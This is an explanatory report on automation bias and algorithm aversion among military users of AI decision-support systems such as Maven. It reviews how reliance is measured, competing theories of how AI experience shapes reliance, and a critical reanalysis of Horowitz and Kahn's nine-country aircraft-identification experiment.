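# Automation bias among military personnel and how AI experience and training change it

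## Automation bias, algorithm aversion and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting an algorithm's advice when the evidence favours following it. Both errors now matter to armed forces because officers and analysts work with software that recommends what to look at, how to classify it and what to strike. A person can still refuse these recommendations, but this protects against the software's mistakes only to the extent that the person can tell good advice from bad.

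### Decision-support systems and Maven

A decision-support system is software that recommends an identification, target or course of action which a person can accept or reject. Newer systems do more than recommend. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists six functions: taking in and organising many kinds of data, producing information suited to each user's role, letting users build their own displays, automating some of the steps that carry out a decision, giving different users a common picture, and passing data straight to existing systems so that nobody has to retype it. An artillery staff officer, for instance, would see likely threats, a suggested order for engaging them and the units best placed to do so.

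The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US military. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) followed the Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it refined its version through exercises. The software draws on satellite and other sensor data, and computer-vision algorithms highlight images for intelligence analysts to review. Soldiers choose targets with the algorithms' help. The software then sends the strike request up the chain of command for approval, passes it to a firing unit and stores the damage assessment. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war, and Army leaders hope eventually to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

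Use of Maven has spread quickly beyond a small group of specialists. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the number of active users at 20,000 by 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, and linked the growth to the war with Iran. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or field) was already using Maven by March. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including reserves, in October.

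### Relying too much and relying too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an automated system, as when the software marks a lorry as a missile launcher and the analyst confirms it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the software leaves a real launcher unmarked and the analyst never opens the image.

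Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, connect both to a drop in vigilance. People monitor the system and the task less closely, and give the system more responsibility than its designers intended. One of their civilian examples is the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, because those who relied on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was wrong. The paper groups the causes into the user's knowledge and confidence, the design of the system and its interface, and the rules of the organisation.

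*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that if standing procedures call for a crew to trust a system more than it deserves, the resulting error comes from decisions high up in the organisation, and the individual operator may not be biased.

Kahn and colleagues count automation bias and algorithm aversion separately because low automation bias does not imply algorithm aversion. Someone who accepts all of a system's advice cannot be averse to it, but someone who catches its mistakes may or may not also reject its good advice. Aversion gets less attention, partly because people tend to blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, but it can do as much damage in practice.

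Calibrated reliance is following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers mostly use the term "appropriate reliance", which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out is not well defined in the literature. One common definition requires people to agree with the system whenever it is right and disagree whenever it is wrong. Only an all-knowing user could do this every time. The definition of calibrated reliance says "likely" because an operator has to decide before anyone knows the answer.

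### The four outcomes of advice

In the usual experiment, a participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. The switching rate is the share of trials in which the participant changes the first answer after seeing the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 used some form of this procedure. Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants or crowd workers, so the method has rarely been tried with trained professionals.

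Kahn and colleagues had participants classify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and sorted their responses into four outcomes based on whether they followed the advice they received and whether it was right. They code following right advice as correct use, following wrong advice as automation bias, rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion, and rejecting wrong advice as a correct rejection.

A switching rate counts these outcomes together. Suppose, in an invented exercise, that two operators, A and B, must identify each contact as friend or foe. Each disagrees with the system in 100 trials, and the system is right in 60 of them and wrong in 40. Each operator switches to the system's answer 30 times.

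| Advice | Response | Outcome | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (60 trials) | Switches | Correct use | 18 | 28 |
| Right (60 trials) | Keeps first answer | Algorithm aversion | 42 | 32 |
| Wrong (40 trials) | Switches | Commission error | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong (40 trials) | Keeps first answer | Correct rejection | 28 | 38 |
| All 100 trials | | Final answers right | 46 | 66 |

Operator A follows 30% of the wrong advice and rejects 70% of the right advice. He follows good and bad advice at the same rate, so he does no better than chance at telling them apart. Operator B also rejects much of the right advice (53%), but he follows only 5% of the wrong advice. An instructor who saw only the switching rates would judge the two men equally prone to automation bias, although A makes six times as many commission errors.

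*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two better measures, a pair of ratios that keep the two errors apart. Relative AI reliance is the share of trials in which the person switched, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right (0.30 for A and 0.47 for B). Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong (0.70 for A and 0.95 for B). A perfect operator would score 1 on both.

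The choice of which trials to count can change a result considerably. A's 12 commission errors are 30% of the trials with wrong advice but only 12% of all his disagreements with the system, so two studies can report very different rates for the same behaviour. Including trials in which the person and the system agreed from the start can also distort the result. People rarely change their answers in those trials, so counting every unchanged answer as a rejection would record agreement as aversion. The two ratios avoid this by leaving such trials out.

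An overall score for appropriate reliance can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to AI advice raised that score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the advice more, and the increase did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. When a system is right more often than wrong, following it more raises the score even if people have not become better at judging its advice.

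This design mostly fails to capture omission errors. Kahn and colleagues could not test for them because participants in the trials without advice had no second chance to answer. The design also differs from real work, where an analyst using Maven may see the image the software has highlighted before forming any view of it. Participants in the three-step experiment give their own answer first, which probably makes them more likely to stand by it. If so, these experiments understate how often analysts follow wrong advice in ordinary use.

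### When deferring is correct

Following a better-informed adviser is not in itself a bias. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the F/A-18, a US Navy fighter. During a catapult launch from a carrier, even elite pilots keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe departure and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells them to stay out of the loop while monitoring the launch closely.

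For a task with two possible answers the arithmetic is short. Let $p$ be the person's accuracy and $q$ the system's, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the system is right is

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p)+p(1-q)}$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $q$ is greater than $p$, so a person with no other information should defer to a system that is more accurate than they are and overrule one that is less accurate. The threshold is the same even if the mistakes are not independent, though the probabilities change.

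In the practice rounds of the aircraft task, the young members of the public whom Kahn and colleagues studied scored 52% on average, about chance, and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point scored 77%. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time. When a person with 52% accuracy disagrees with it, the probability that the system is right is 79%. That probability falls to 54% for a person with 77% accuracy and to 31% for an expert with 90% accuracy, so the expert should keep their own answer.

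The person at 52% therefore does best by switching every time. He will then follow every piece of wrong advice he disagrees with, and a scorer who looked only at those trials would record the maximum possible automation bias. A commission error is thus weak evidence of bias unless the person had some way to tell that the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues faced this problem because they randomised whether the advice was right but told some participants that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training. A participant who could barely do the task had good reason to take that seriously. The researchers therefore counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide. This helps a good deal, but a novice with only a few seconds may still be unable to make the check.

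Researchers differ over what to call blanket deference. For Raees and Papangelis, people who accept everything from a highly accurate system may perform well, but they are merely complying, since they do not distinguish right advice from wrong. In *Explain To Decide* (2023), the judgement depends on the relative accuracy of the person and the machine. In the invented exercise, accepting every recommendation would give 60 right answers, against 46 for Operator A and 40 for someone who never switches, so A would have done better to defer every time. Only Operator B, with 66, did better than the software alone. If an army puts a person in the chain to catch the software's errors, blanket deference would defeat that purpose, even though it may be that person's best policy.

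To do what B does, an operator needs some sign of when the system is likely to fail. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm's performance had dropped as the weather changed, and who worked with the developers to improve it. An operator who knows this can rely on the software more in clear weather and check its output more carefully when the weather is bad.

### Stated trust and observed reliance

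Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. People may rely on a system more or less than they trust it. A staff officer may distrust a system but use it because the pace of work leaves no alternative, or think highly of it and still check each recommendation.

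People's stated reliance on an AI system and their actual use of its advice tend to be only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.425 between what participants said about relying on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. The study measured agreement with the system whether the system was right or wrong, so the correlation does not show whether participants who trusted it more made more mistakes.

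Kahn and colleagues measure behaviour and attitudes separately. They observe switching during the aircraft trials, then ask participants whether they agree with seven statements, including that AI is sinister and that it is more accurate than people. Because the questions come last, the trials may have influenced the answers, and the researchers suggest that future work measure trust both before and after. A survey in which officers say they trust AI gives some indication of their willingness to adopt it, but measuring how often they would follow a wrong identification requires giving them wrong advice and observing what they do.

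## Theories of how experience with AI changes reliance on it

Some operators are better than others at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Their experience with AI may be part of the reason, but researchers disagree about how. One theory holds that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much and that further learning corrects this. Another holds that people over-rely on AI because of where they direct their attention, which knowledge of AI may do little to change. The disagreement matters to an army that plans a short course for every user, because the course could increase over-reliance if the first theory is right.

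### The hypothesised curve

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that reliance on AI rises and then falls back as people learn more about it. They measure each person's AI background with a survey index that combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

People with no background in AI tend to fear or reject unfamiliar technology, so they lean towards algorithm aversion. People with a little background know enough to think they understand AI but not to recognise where it fails, which makes them the most prone to automation bias. People with a substantial background know what algorithms do well and when to check them, so their reliance should roughly match the system's accuracy. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a language model that cites a nonexistent article under a real author's name. A user who knows that models invent references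 will look the article up, but a newcomer may not.

The hypothesis is fairly loose because it describes each group only as "relatively" averse, over-reliant or appropriately reliant, and does not specify how much background moves a person from one group to the next. A peak in reliance at almost any level of background would fit it, although a steady rise or fall would count against it. Horowitz and Kahn tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries.

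They also predicted that people would rely more on AI if they trust it in general, and more on any adviser whose testing and training they have heard about. They expected people who are confident in their own ability at the task to rely less on advice. Background in AI is different from skill at the task, since an officer may know a lot about machine learning but little about aircraft.

The same paper describes a second curve, for the technology itself. Early hype gives way to disappointment, but as the technology matures, users regain confidence and settle into a stable overconfidence. This is hard to reconcile with the first curve, under which a soldier who has worked for years with a good, mature system should rely on it appropriately rather than too much.

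### Overconfident beginners

Horowitz and Kahn based the middle of their curve on psychological research about beginners. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) ran six studies. In four of them, participants learned a task from several imperfect cues, such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from symptoms. According to an essay Dunning co-wrote, *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (Hot Air, 2022), the diseases were fictitious, so nobody had experience diagnosing them, and participants learned after every case whether they had been right.

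Participants began cautiously. Duke, in *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, puts their initial accuracy at 55% and their own estimate of it at 50%. After a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy, which Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble". This happened because participants formed theories from very few cases. Someone who gets three diagnoses right, partly by luck, concludes that their rule is sound. Later cases contradicted these theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved. The other two studies found a similar pattern in financial literacy, where self-ratings rose sharply among young adults and then levelled off, while knowledge grew slowly throughout adulthood.

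These results support the middle of the curve better than its right-hand end. Horowitz and Kahn write that overconfidence declines as people gain experience, but in the disease studies confidence began to rise again after the pause, and in the financial data it rose again in late adulthood. The pause also came from feedback that corrected the participants' theories, and an analyst who never finds out whether an identification was correct would not get that correction.

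A larger problem with the argument is that the participants in the disease studies were overconfident in their own diagnoses. Horowitz and Kahn's own prediction about self-confidence implies that people who overrate their skill at identifying aircraft should reject the software's advice. Overconfidence would produce automation bias only if people overrated their understanding of AI and also believed that AI works well. A beginner who was just as sure that AI is useless would show algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn assume that a limited background leads people to overrate what a technology can do, which is plausible, but the disease studies did not test it.

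Research on other subjects supports the idea that a little knowledge can be worse than none. In Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, a researcher says that confidence about science grows much faster than knowledge, with a gap between the two at intermediate levels that does not appear among beginners. The Learning Scientists' *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence* warns that people who read only a headline or a social media post may be more confident and less accurate than if they had read nothing. A half-hour briefing on AI could plausibly have the same effect, though neither source concerns AI.

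### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

Horowitz and Kahn call their curve a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, after a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning. According to the British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, participants who scored in the bottom quarter on that paper's test of judging humour greatly overestimated how well they had done compared with others, while those in the top quarter underestimated themselves by a smaller amount. Many online explanations instead show a graph of confidence against competence that is not based on real data.

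Kruger and Dunning's actual finding gives the curve little support. They found the greatest overestimation among the worst performers, whereas Horowitz and Kahn found the greatest over-reliance among people just above the lowest level of knowledge. The two findings do not flatly contradict each other, because poor performance is different from inexperience, and people who judge humour badly have still had plenty of practice. But the beginner's bubble is a much better basis for expecting a peak in the middle of the curve.

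Critics argue that the effect is partly a statistical artefact. Suppose that nobody has any insight into their own ability and everyone guesses the 60th percentile, because most people think they are somewhat above average. The bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, will overestimate themselves by 47.5 points on average, and the top quarter, at the 87.5th, will underestimate themselves by 27.5. The pattern appears even though weak performers have no less insight into their ability than strong ones. Luck in the test adds to it, because some people land in the bottom quarter on a bad day and their reasonable self-estimates then look inflated.

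Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this objection in 2002. Kruger and Dunning replied the same year that their critics had used unreliable tests and that the artefact could not account for their own experimental results. In one of the original experiments, they had taught some participants logic, and the weakest performers then judged their own earlier work more accurately. A lesson would not change a purely statistical pattern. The reply supports well the claim that skill brings some self-knowledge, but the critics may still be right that the usual graph exaggerates the effect.

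Later work by Yuhan Han and Dunning is more relevant to the upper end of Horowitz and Kahn's curve. According to the John Templeton Foundation, they quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and recorded how confident each person was in each answer. The experts were less overconfident on average. However, average overconfidence can fall just because experts get more answers right, and to catch a system's mistake, a person has to doubt the particular answer that is wrong.

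### Attention and the expert

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, explain automation bias with little reference to what people know about AI. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and complacency. Complacency, the poor monitoring of an automated system, appears when an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

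A radar operator might have to answer the radio, keep a log and watch software that classifies aircraft. The radio and log work stops if he neglects it, but the software keeps running without him. Each time he checks the software and finds nothing wrong, the next check seems less worthwhile, so he checks less often. When the software finally makes a mistake, he is probably busy with something else.

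Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias depends on attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and found that training and instructions did not prevent it. Experience may even worsen the bias, since experienced users have seen the system succeed more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made significantly more errors with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

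Divided attention cannot fully explain automation bias, because people also show it when they have only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace. Studies of pilots and radiologists have had conflicting results on whether experienced practitioners are more or less prone to it. The attention account therefore gives good reason to doubt that expertise makes people immune, but it does not show that expertise makes no difference.

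### Mental shortcuts and over-trust

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two explanations of automation bias that earlier work often treated as one. On the mental-shortcut account, people save effort by accepting the system's output instead of looking at the evidence, even if they don't think the system is wiser than they are. On the over-trust account, people believe the system is more capable than it is, and may follow it even after seeing evidence that it is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when a person fails to consult contrary evidence, and strong when a person consults it and follows the system anyway.

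On either account, the contrary evidence must be accessible to the user. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count an error as automation bias if an unreasonable workload left the user no time to check.

The best evidence they give for strong automation bias is a game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Players saw another player's record and judged how likely that player was to cooperate, then received advice and decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

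A sceptic could reply that these players were unsure of themselves and reasonably deferred to a source they thought better informed. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with an imagined loan officer who thinks an applicant is creditworthy but mildly doubts his own judgement. An AI system rates the applicant a high risk. The officer knows that its data contain too few people with irregular earnings, such as this applicant, but he defers because the system has usually been right. Jovchevski and colleagues count this as bias because he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. The example works only because the officer knows about the gap in the data, since a colleague who didn't know could reasonably defer. Teaching people where a system fails therefore makes it harder to excuse them when they follow its bad advice.

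How much each account matters probably depends on how hard it is to get the evidence. Skitka and colleagues found that when all the information was visible, believing that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether people followed wrong recommendations. When people had to search for the information, that belief mattered much less than vigilance and effort.

The difference is easier to see if the task of catching an error is split into stages. The operator has to look at the contrary evidence, recognise that it conflicts with the advice, and act on it:

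$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{look}) \times P(\text{recognise} \mid \text{look}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{recognise})$$

The figures below are invented.

| Operator | Looks | Recognises | Acts | Catches the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who checks | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Expert who seldom checks | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Expert who over-trusts the system | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
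| Expert who checks and acts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Lessons about how AI works should mainly improve recognition, which both weak experts already have. The expert who seldom checks needs a habit of checking or a reason to check. Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer commission and omission errors when they knew beforehand that they would be held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Holding them accountable for a side task did not help.

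Experts who over-trust a system need a more accurate idea of how often it fails, but teaching them this can backfire. Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining why the aid might err then increased their trust in it. A lecture on why a system fails, meant to make soldiers careful, may reassure them instead.

Jovchevski and colleagues mention training only in passing and prefer changes to the software. They suggest prompts that make users reconsider a recommendation, and displays of the evidence against it. They accept that the prompts do not suit decisions people must make within seconds.

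### AI literacy and the wish to use AI

Consumer research challenges the lower end of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where people who know nothing about AI avoid it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's factual knowledge of AI and measured their willingness to use it. Across seven studies, people who knew less were generally more willing. Among 234 undergraduates, for example, ten more correct answers on a 25-question test went with about half a point less willingness, on a five-point scale, to use a chatbot for written assignments. Most people expect greater knowledge to go with greater willingness, as did all 36 insurance executives the researchers asked.

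One theory is that people who don't know how AI works are keener to use it because it seems magical to them and inspires awe. In a study of 1,000 adults, those who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they rated its abilities lower and feared it more.

The finding weakens Horowitz and Kahn's assumption that lack of knowledge about AI leads people to reject it, but it does not refute the curve. Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, and did not test whether people followed wrong advice. They also fitted straight lines to their data, which would not reveal a hump.

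The effect of AI knowledge also depends on the task. In their last study, with 1,006 participants, people who knew less about AI were keener to use it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while people who knew more were keener to use it for tasks that do not, such as checking facts. Classifying an aircraft from its features looks more like checking facts, so for that task the results agree with the rising part of the curve. Drafting a commander's assessment of what the enemy intends may be closer to writing an opinion piece, so the staff who know least about AI could be the most eager to use it for that.

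The study also found that, among 401 adults, those who knew less about AI reported using it more often, with a correlation of about −0.28. This is a problem for Horowitz and Kahn's index of AI background, which adds knowledge and use together. A person who uses AI constantly but understands little of it could receive the same score as one who understands it well but seldom uses it, and the theory gives no reason to expect them to respond to wrong advice in the same way.

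Tully and colleagues suggest that teaching people about AI may reduce its appeal, but they did not test whether a course would do this or change how people respond to bad advice.

### Rival predictions for soldiers

Kahn and colleagues set out opposing predictions for future officers, using West Point cadets as their example. One prediction is that cadets will show more automation bias than the public. Armies are trying to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, and this pressure could lead officers to delegate decisions even to systems they know make errors. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the result automation bias if the pace leaves no time for any check. The harm would be the same, however, and training the operator would not prevent it.

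Officers may also be so aware of their own limits in a fast battle that they rely on machines they expect to be more accurate and miss signs that those machines are failing. This error comes from too little self-confidence, unlike the overconfidence of the beginner's bubble. The officers' humility becomes a bias only if they ignore a warning they could have used.

Finally, the average officer may lack the technical training to understand how AI goes wrong. Whether this makes officers more prone to automation bias depends on how much they already know about AI. On Horowitz and Kahn's curve, officers with a little background are the most prone to it, while officers with none should be too sceptical of AI.

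The opposite prediction is that cadets will show less automation bias. West Point teaches all of them, including those who study English or political science, about military technology, decision-making and the responsible use of both, and it trains them to work with AI tools. Cadets also expect to use such systems in combat, so they have a personal reason to learn to use them well. Skitka's result on accountability gives this prediction some support, provided that the army holds officers accountable for accuracy rather than rewarding speed alone. The attention account supports it less, since a motivated and well-taught officer can still fail to look at the screen.

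Kahn and colleagues predict less algorithm aversion among cadets in either case, because military training accustoms them to decision-support systems. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more wary of algorithms as the stakes rose, and cadets' future decisions about whom to strike will have very high stakes. An officer who fears a wrongful strike may reject the software's good advice as well as its bad advice.

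## The nine-country experiment on AI background and reliance

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested their curve on 9,016 adults in nine countries, using an aircraft identification task. Participants with some AI background changed their answers on an AI's advice more often than those with almost none, while those with the most background did so less often than the middle group. The evidence for the rise is fairly good, but the fall was measured in a small number of people, and there is only limited evidence that they judged the advice better.

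The figures below come from the June 2023 preprint. Horowitz and Kahn published the article in *International Studies Quarterly* in March 2024 and draw the same conclusions in its abstract, but the published tables may differ in detail.

### The aircraft identification task

Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft, with a clear view and no time limit, and found out after each answer whether it was right.

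Ten test rounds followed, in which participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In the first five rounds, they could see enough to work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features could be completely hidden, which left no way to be sure.

After participants gave a first answer, a "team member" offered an identification. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said that it either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still being tested and trained. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and gave a final one. In about one round in nine, they received a message instead of advice saying that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

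The computer chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how the survey had described the adviser. An AI described as well tested and one described as unfinished were therefore each right about half the time. The experiment is a clean test of how descriptions affect behaviour, but a poor test of whether people match their reliance to a system's accuracy, because the descriptions were unrelated to accuracy.

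### Why the sample was the general public

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. All nine have national AI strategies and large investments in the technology, and they include democracies and autocracies. The samples represent all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represent adults in cities.

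Horowitz and Kahn give several reasons for studying the public to learn about soldiers. They argue that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, so the views of senior officials matter less, and they saw no reason to think that such personnel would perform the task differently from anyone else. They also argue that the public is often a good stand-in for elites, who have not had decades of experience with AI either. They cite research that found little difference in quality between expert and public decisions. Comparable elite samples from nine countries would also have been hard to obtain.

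The practical argument is strong, but the claim that serving personnel would perform like everyone else is much weaker. Respondents identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 2.5, and West Point cadets later did far better on the same task. People who can barely do a task must either guess or take advice, while operators who can do it can also check the advice. Horowitz and Kahn suggest repeating the work with people involved in national security and with other military tasks.

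### The AI background index

The index has three parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Kahn and colleagues later printed the questions.

Two quiz questions measured knowledge of AI. The first listed statements about AI, such as that machine learning is a type of AI, and asked respondents to select all the correct ones. The second asked what types of AI there are, and the expected answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, which are three ways of training a model. Familiarity ranged from never having heard of AI, through hearing about it in the news or from friends, to extensive work in AI research. Experience covered programming and nine applications, including translation software, film recommendations and self-driving cars. For each application, respondents said whether they had used it and whether they thought it used AI.

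Horowitz and Kahn combined the parts as follows:

$$\text{AI background} = \tfrac{1}{5}\,\text{knowledge} + \tfrac{2}{5}\,\text{familiarity} + \tfrac{2}{5}\,\text{experience}$$

The index gives knowledge half the weight of the other parts because the quiz was so hard. Only 25 people (0.28%) answered both questions correctly, perhaps partly because one question required selecting every correct statement. Most people scored low on the index as a whole. The median was about 0.20, the mean was about 0.23, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31. The highest score is listed as 0.86 in the summary table but 0.90 in the text.

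With these weights, full marks for knowledge add only 0.2 to the score, and someone with full marks for familiarity and experience would reach 0.8 without answering either quiz question correctly. Neither question covers where AI fails, although the theory depends on experienced people knowing this.

The choice of weights also affects where a person falls on the curve. When Kahn and colleagues gave the survey to cadets, more of whom passed the quiz, they weighted the three parts equally. With this change, the index score of a hypothetical respondent with 1 for knowledge and 0.1 for each of the other parts would rise from 0.28 to 0.40, even though their answers stayed the same. An army therefore could not apply a threshold from one version of the index to scores from the other.

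### The rise and fall in switching

Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Among those advised by an AI, the raw switching rate rose steadily from the lowest AI background scores and peaked near the average score, a little above 0.2. It then fell and levelled out beyond a score of about 0.31.

Horowitz and Kahn also used logistic regressions to estimate how the probability of switching changed with AI background, holding constant other factors including age, education, political views, the difficulty of the round and the country. They included both AI background and its square so that the fitted line could curve, and did the same for each part of the index.

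| Measure | Switching at the lowest value | Switching at the peak | Switching at the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| AI background (all three) | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Familiarity has by far the largest hump, and it predicts switching better than the combined index does. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which values closer to zero are better, is −14,203, compared with −14,236 for the index on the same 26,214 answers. Familiarity largely measures how much contact people have had with the subject, so the rise may come more from exposure than from understanding. Reliance on this measure did not fall all the way back to its starting level, as the most familiar respondents switched slightly more than the least familiar (22% against 19%).

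None of these models predicts individual answers well. The pseudo-R², a rough guide to how much a logistic model explains, is 0.007 for the model that includes the combined index and all the other factors. The curve shows a modest average difference between groups, and an instructor could not use a soldier's score to predict whether that soldier would follow a particular piece of advice.

The regressions may also have left out many of the novices whose aversion to AI they were meant to estimate. Participants gave 39,903 answers after AI advice, but the regressions use only about two-thirds of them, because many respondents had no score for political views or for trust in AI. The trust questions allowed "don't know" as an answer, and people who know nothing about AI are probably the most likely to choose it.

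### Redrawing the fitted curve

Horowitz and Kahn describe the fitted curve by its start, peak and end, but their coefficients determine everything in between. The working here is not in their paper. Let $x$ be a person's AI background and $p(x)$ the predicted switching rate under AI advice. If the curve starts at the reported 20%, then

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = \ln\frac{0.20}{0.80} + 1.289x - 1.547x^2$$

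The left-hand side is the log-odds of switching. It is highest where its slope, $1.289 - 3.094x$, equals zero, which gives

$$x = \frac{1.289}{3.094} \approx 0.42$$

| AI background | Position in the sample | Predicted switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest score | 20.0% |
| 0.20 | About the median | 23.3% |
| 0.31 | Three-quarters of respondents score lower | 24.3% |
| 0.42 | Fitted peak | 24.6% |
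| 0.60 | Far above most respondents | 23.7% |
| 0.86 | Highest score in the summary table | 19.4% |
| 1.00 | Nobody scored this high | 16.2% |

The formula reproduces the reported 25% and 16%. But the 16% applies to a perfect score on every part of the index, which nobody achieved. At the highest score anyone achieved, the predicted rate is about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The result is also about 19% if the highest score is taken as 0.90. The predicted rate falls below the rate for people with no AI background only at scores above 0.83.

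The predicted rate rises by more than three points between scores of 0 and 0.20, but varies by little more than one point between 0.20 and 0.60. About half the sample scored above 0.20, and very few can have scored above 0.60, so the curve is nearly flat across the upper half of the sample. The main difference is therefore between people with almost no AI background and everyone else.

The raw averages peak near 0.2, whereas the fitted curve peaks near 0.42. Part of the gap comes from the control variables and the missing answers. Part probably also comes from fitting a quadratic, which has to be symmetrical around its peak. If real switching rose quickly and then declined slowly, a quadratic would place the peak too far to the right. The gap matters for anyone planning a course because, for a person at 0.3, more AI background goes with less switching in the raw averages but slightly more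 in the fitted curve.

### Evidence for the levelling off

In the published abstract, Horowitz and Kahn write that automation bias appears at lower levels of knowledge before "leveling off" at the highest levels of AI background. A quadratic model cannot show this leveling off, because past the peak its log-odds fall more and more steeply regardless of how experienced people actually behave. The evidence for a plateau therefore comes only from the raw averages, in a range where respondents become scarce. The highest score, 0.86, is more than four standard deviations above the mean.

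The fall itself also needs checking. Simonsohn (2017) warns in *Two-lines*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, that quadratic regressions cannot diagnose a U-shape, whether upright or inverted. A later journal article, *Two Lines*, gives the example of a logarithm, which rises ever more slowly but never turns down. A quadratic fitted to such a curve can wrongly show a turning point, and in some conditions it always does.

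The experiment is vulnerable to this error because more than three-quarters of the respondents scored below the fitted peak. If switching actually rose among people with little background and then stayed flat, the squared term would still be negative, and the fitted curve would fall at the upper end, where there are few respondents to check it against. *Two Lines* recommends fitting one straight line to low values and another to high values, and accepting a hump only if the first line rises and the second falls. Horowitz and Kahn do not report such a test in the preprint.

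The raw averages, which do not depend on the quadratic, do fall after their peak, so the downturn is probably real. However, they do not adjust for age, education or country. The experiment supports the claim that reliance rises as AI background increases from very low levels. It gives some evidence of a later fall but cannot establish a plateau.

The curve is also difficult to apply to training because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone who was learning about AI. Those who scored 0.6 may include programmers who were sceptical of software long before they knew much about AI. The regressions control for education but not for temperament or occupation. A soldier who takes a course might move along the curve, but the experiment did not test this.

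### Switching and appropriate reliance

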